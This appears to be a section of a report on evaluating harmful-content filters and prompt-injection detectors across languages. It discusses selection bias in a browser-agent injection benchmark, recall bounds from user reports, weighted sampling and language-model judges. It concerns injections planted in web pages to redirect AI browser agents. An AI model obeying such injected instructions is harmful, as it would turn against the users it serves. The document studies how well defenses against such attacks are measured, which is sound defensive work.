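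The right-hand column is even less balanced. Only English and Spanish have at least 200 injections. Most attacks on Russian pages must be in another language, so a good score on those pages is weak evidence that a filter catches attacks written in Russian. Attackers may prefer English because the AI agents they target understand it well. But the way Chen and colleagues found the attacks could also have made other languages look rarer than they are.

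### Harm that existing filters missed

Most of the injections in BrowseSafe++ come from pages that a browser agent visited for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues could not inspect every page, so they took those that an existing classifier had flagged and a sample of those that matched any of 25 text patterns, about 1.15 million pages in total. They then removed duplicates and had three large language models each judge every remaining page twice. They kept only the pages that were judged to contain an injection at least four times out of six, which was about 5% of those judged.

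An attack that neither the classifier nor the patterns detected could not enter the benchmark by this route. About one pair in six instead uses an attack from an earlier dataset, which also had to pass the vote. The vote adds another bias, because GPT-5.5 was both one of the three judges and one of the detectors under test. An attack that it missed both times stayed in only if the other two models caught it both times. The benchmark therefore probably has too few of the attacks that GPT-5.5 is most likely to miss.

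The same problem affects any test that starts from flagged content, and it is worst for the kinds of content that existing filters miss most often. Suppose people post 1,000 attacks in English and 100 in Burmese, and the existing classifier catches 90% of the English ones and 30% of the Burmese ones. A benchmark built from its flags would contain 900 English attacks and 30 Burmese ones. A new filter that catches the same attacks would have a measured recall of 100% in both languages, even though it misses 70 of the 100 Burmese attacks. The benchmark would also make Burmese attacks look less than half as common as they are.

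User reports recover some of the missing harm. Agarwal and colleagues show that they set an upper limit on recall:

recall ≤ correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed misses)

In one example, a platform removes a million items and later confirms 140,000 reports of harmful items it had left up. Its recall cannot exceed 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. But where people rarely report anything, perhaps because the reporting form is not in their language, there are few confirmed misses, so the upper limit on recall stays near 100%. Reports can therefore prove that a filter misses a lot of harmful content, but a lack of reports doesn't prove that it works well.

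### Sampling content that nobody flagged

The direct method is to draw a random sample of items, whether or not a filter flagged them, and have people judge them. Singh and colleagues did this with 1,000 Bluesky posts. They judged 27 to be harmful, and Bluesky had labelled only six of those, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 41%. All six had labels that Bluesky mostly applies automatically. Of the 17 posts with kinds of harm that its staff usually label, such as threats and rudeness, Bluesky had labelled none. Sampling only flagged posts would have shown the labels' high precision but not the harmful posts that Bluesky left unlabelled.

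The amount of human review needed depends mainly on how rare the harm is. The table shows how many random items people would have to judge to find 200 harmful ones in a single language.

| Share of items that are harmful | Items to judge | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7%, as in the Bluesky sample | About 7,400 | 21 hours |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 560 hours |
| 0.002%, as for phishing in Microsoft's 2019 records | 10 million | 28,000 hours |

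A small random sample can still help rule out very frequent misses. If reviewers find no misses among n items, the true rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one miss in 95% of such samples. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) applies this rule to 600 random conversations with a mental-health chatbot, which clinicians reviewed without knowing what the safety classifier had decided. The resulting upper limit is 0.5% of conversations. But if only 1% of conversations involve a risk of suicide or self-harm, the system could miss half of those and still be within that limit.

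Pinterest reduces the cost by giving some items a better chance of selection. Each item's chance is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives items with a very low risk score some chance of selection. Because the company knows each item's chance, it can correct for the uneven sampling by giving more weight to items that were unlikely to be selected. Dobi and colleagues report that samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many harmful items as samples weighted by views alone.

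However, this method helps least with harm that the risk score fails to detect. Suppose a filter gives 2,000 items a high score and 98,000 a low one, all with equal views, and that 400 of the high-scoring items and 200 of the low-scoring ones are harmful. If reviewers judge 1,000 from each group, they will find about 200 harmful items in the first and two in the second. Each of those two represents 98 items, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate of low-scoring harm by half. If the filter gives low scores to most harmful posts in Burmese, the estimate for Burmese will depend on the few that reviewers happen to find. Any single estimate could therefore be far off, even though the estimates would be right on average over many samples.

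Pinterest also has a language model judge the sampled items, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy. Dobi and colleagues estimate that this costs about 95% less than human review. But the model's own false alarms matter a great deal when harm is rare:

measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

If 0.1% of views are of harmful items and the model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure. A company can correct for this if it knows the model's error rates, but those may differ between English and Amharic, so it would still need people who read Amharic to check a sample. A model that shares the filter's weaknesses in Amharic would also miss much of the same harm.

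### Native-written tests and samples by popularity

Native speakers can also write harmful examples, which avoids searching through thousands of harmless posts. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that native speakers write or check every case, pair harmful messages with similar-looking harmless ones, and include mixed-language and romanised text. Vajjala found mislabelled prompts, which is another reason to have native speakers check the labels.

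The main cost is paying enough writers in each language. If only a few people fill in templates, the test provides less information than its number of cases suggests. These tests also go out of date as slang changes, and developers may train on them once they are public. The results only show how a filter handles the harms that the writers thought of. Random samples can show how much of the harm in circulation the filter catches, and can give the writers new examples to work from.

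A tester can measure performance on obscure websites by dividing sites into popularity bands and sampling each band separately. The table compares this method with a plain random sample of 1,800 harmless page loads, using rounded shares from the Chrome data.

| Site's rank | Share of page loads | Plain random sample | Equal sample from each band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 70% | 1,260 | 600 |
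| 10,001 to 1 million | 25% | 450 | 600 |
| Below 1 million | 5% | 90 | 600 |

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 4% of harmless pages on the least popular sites. In the plain sample it would flag about 4 of 90, which is consistent with a true rate from 2% to 11%. In the equal sample it would flag about 24 of 600, which narrows the range to between about 3% and 6%. The tester can still calculate the average for all page loads by weighting each band's rate by its share of page loads. If the rates in the other two bands are 0.5% and 1%, that average is 0.8%. The equal sample gives a less precise figure for popular sites, but this matters little if the filter's makers have already tested it there.

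To isolate the effect of obscurity, the tester would also have to match the bands by language, subject and type of page. Labeling is slow, because a reviewer can't assume that an unknown shop is honest and may have to look up who runs it. At five minutes a page, checking the 600 pages in the bottom band would take 50 hours for one language alone.
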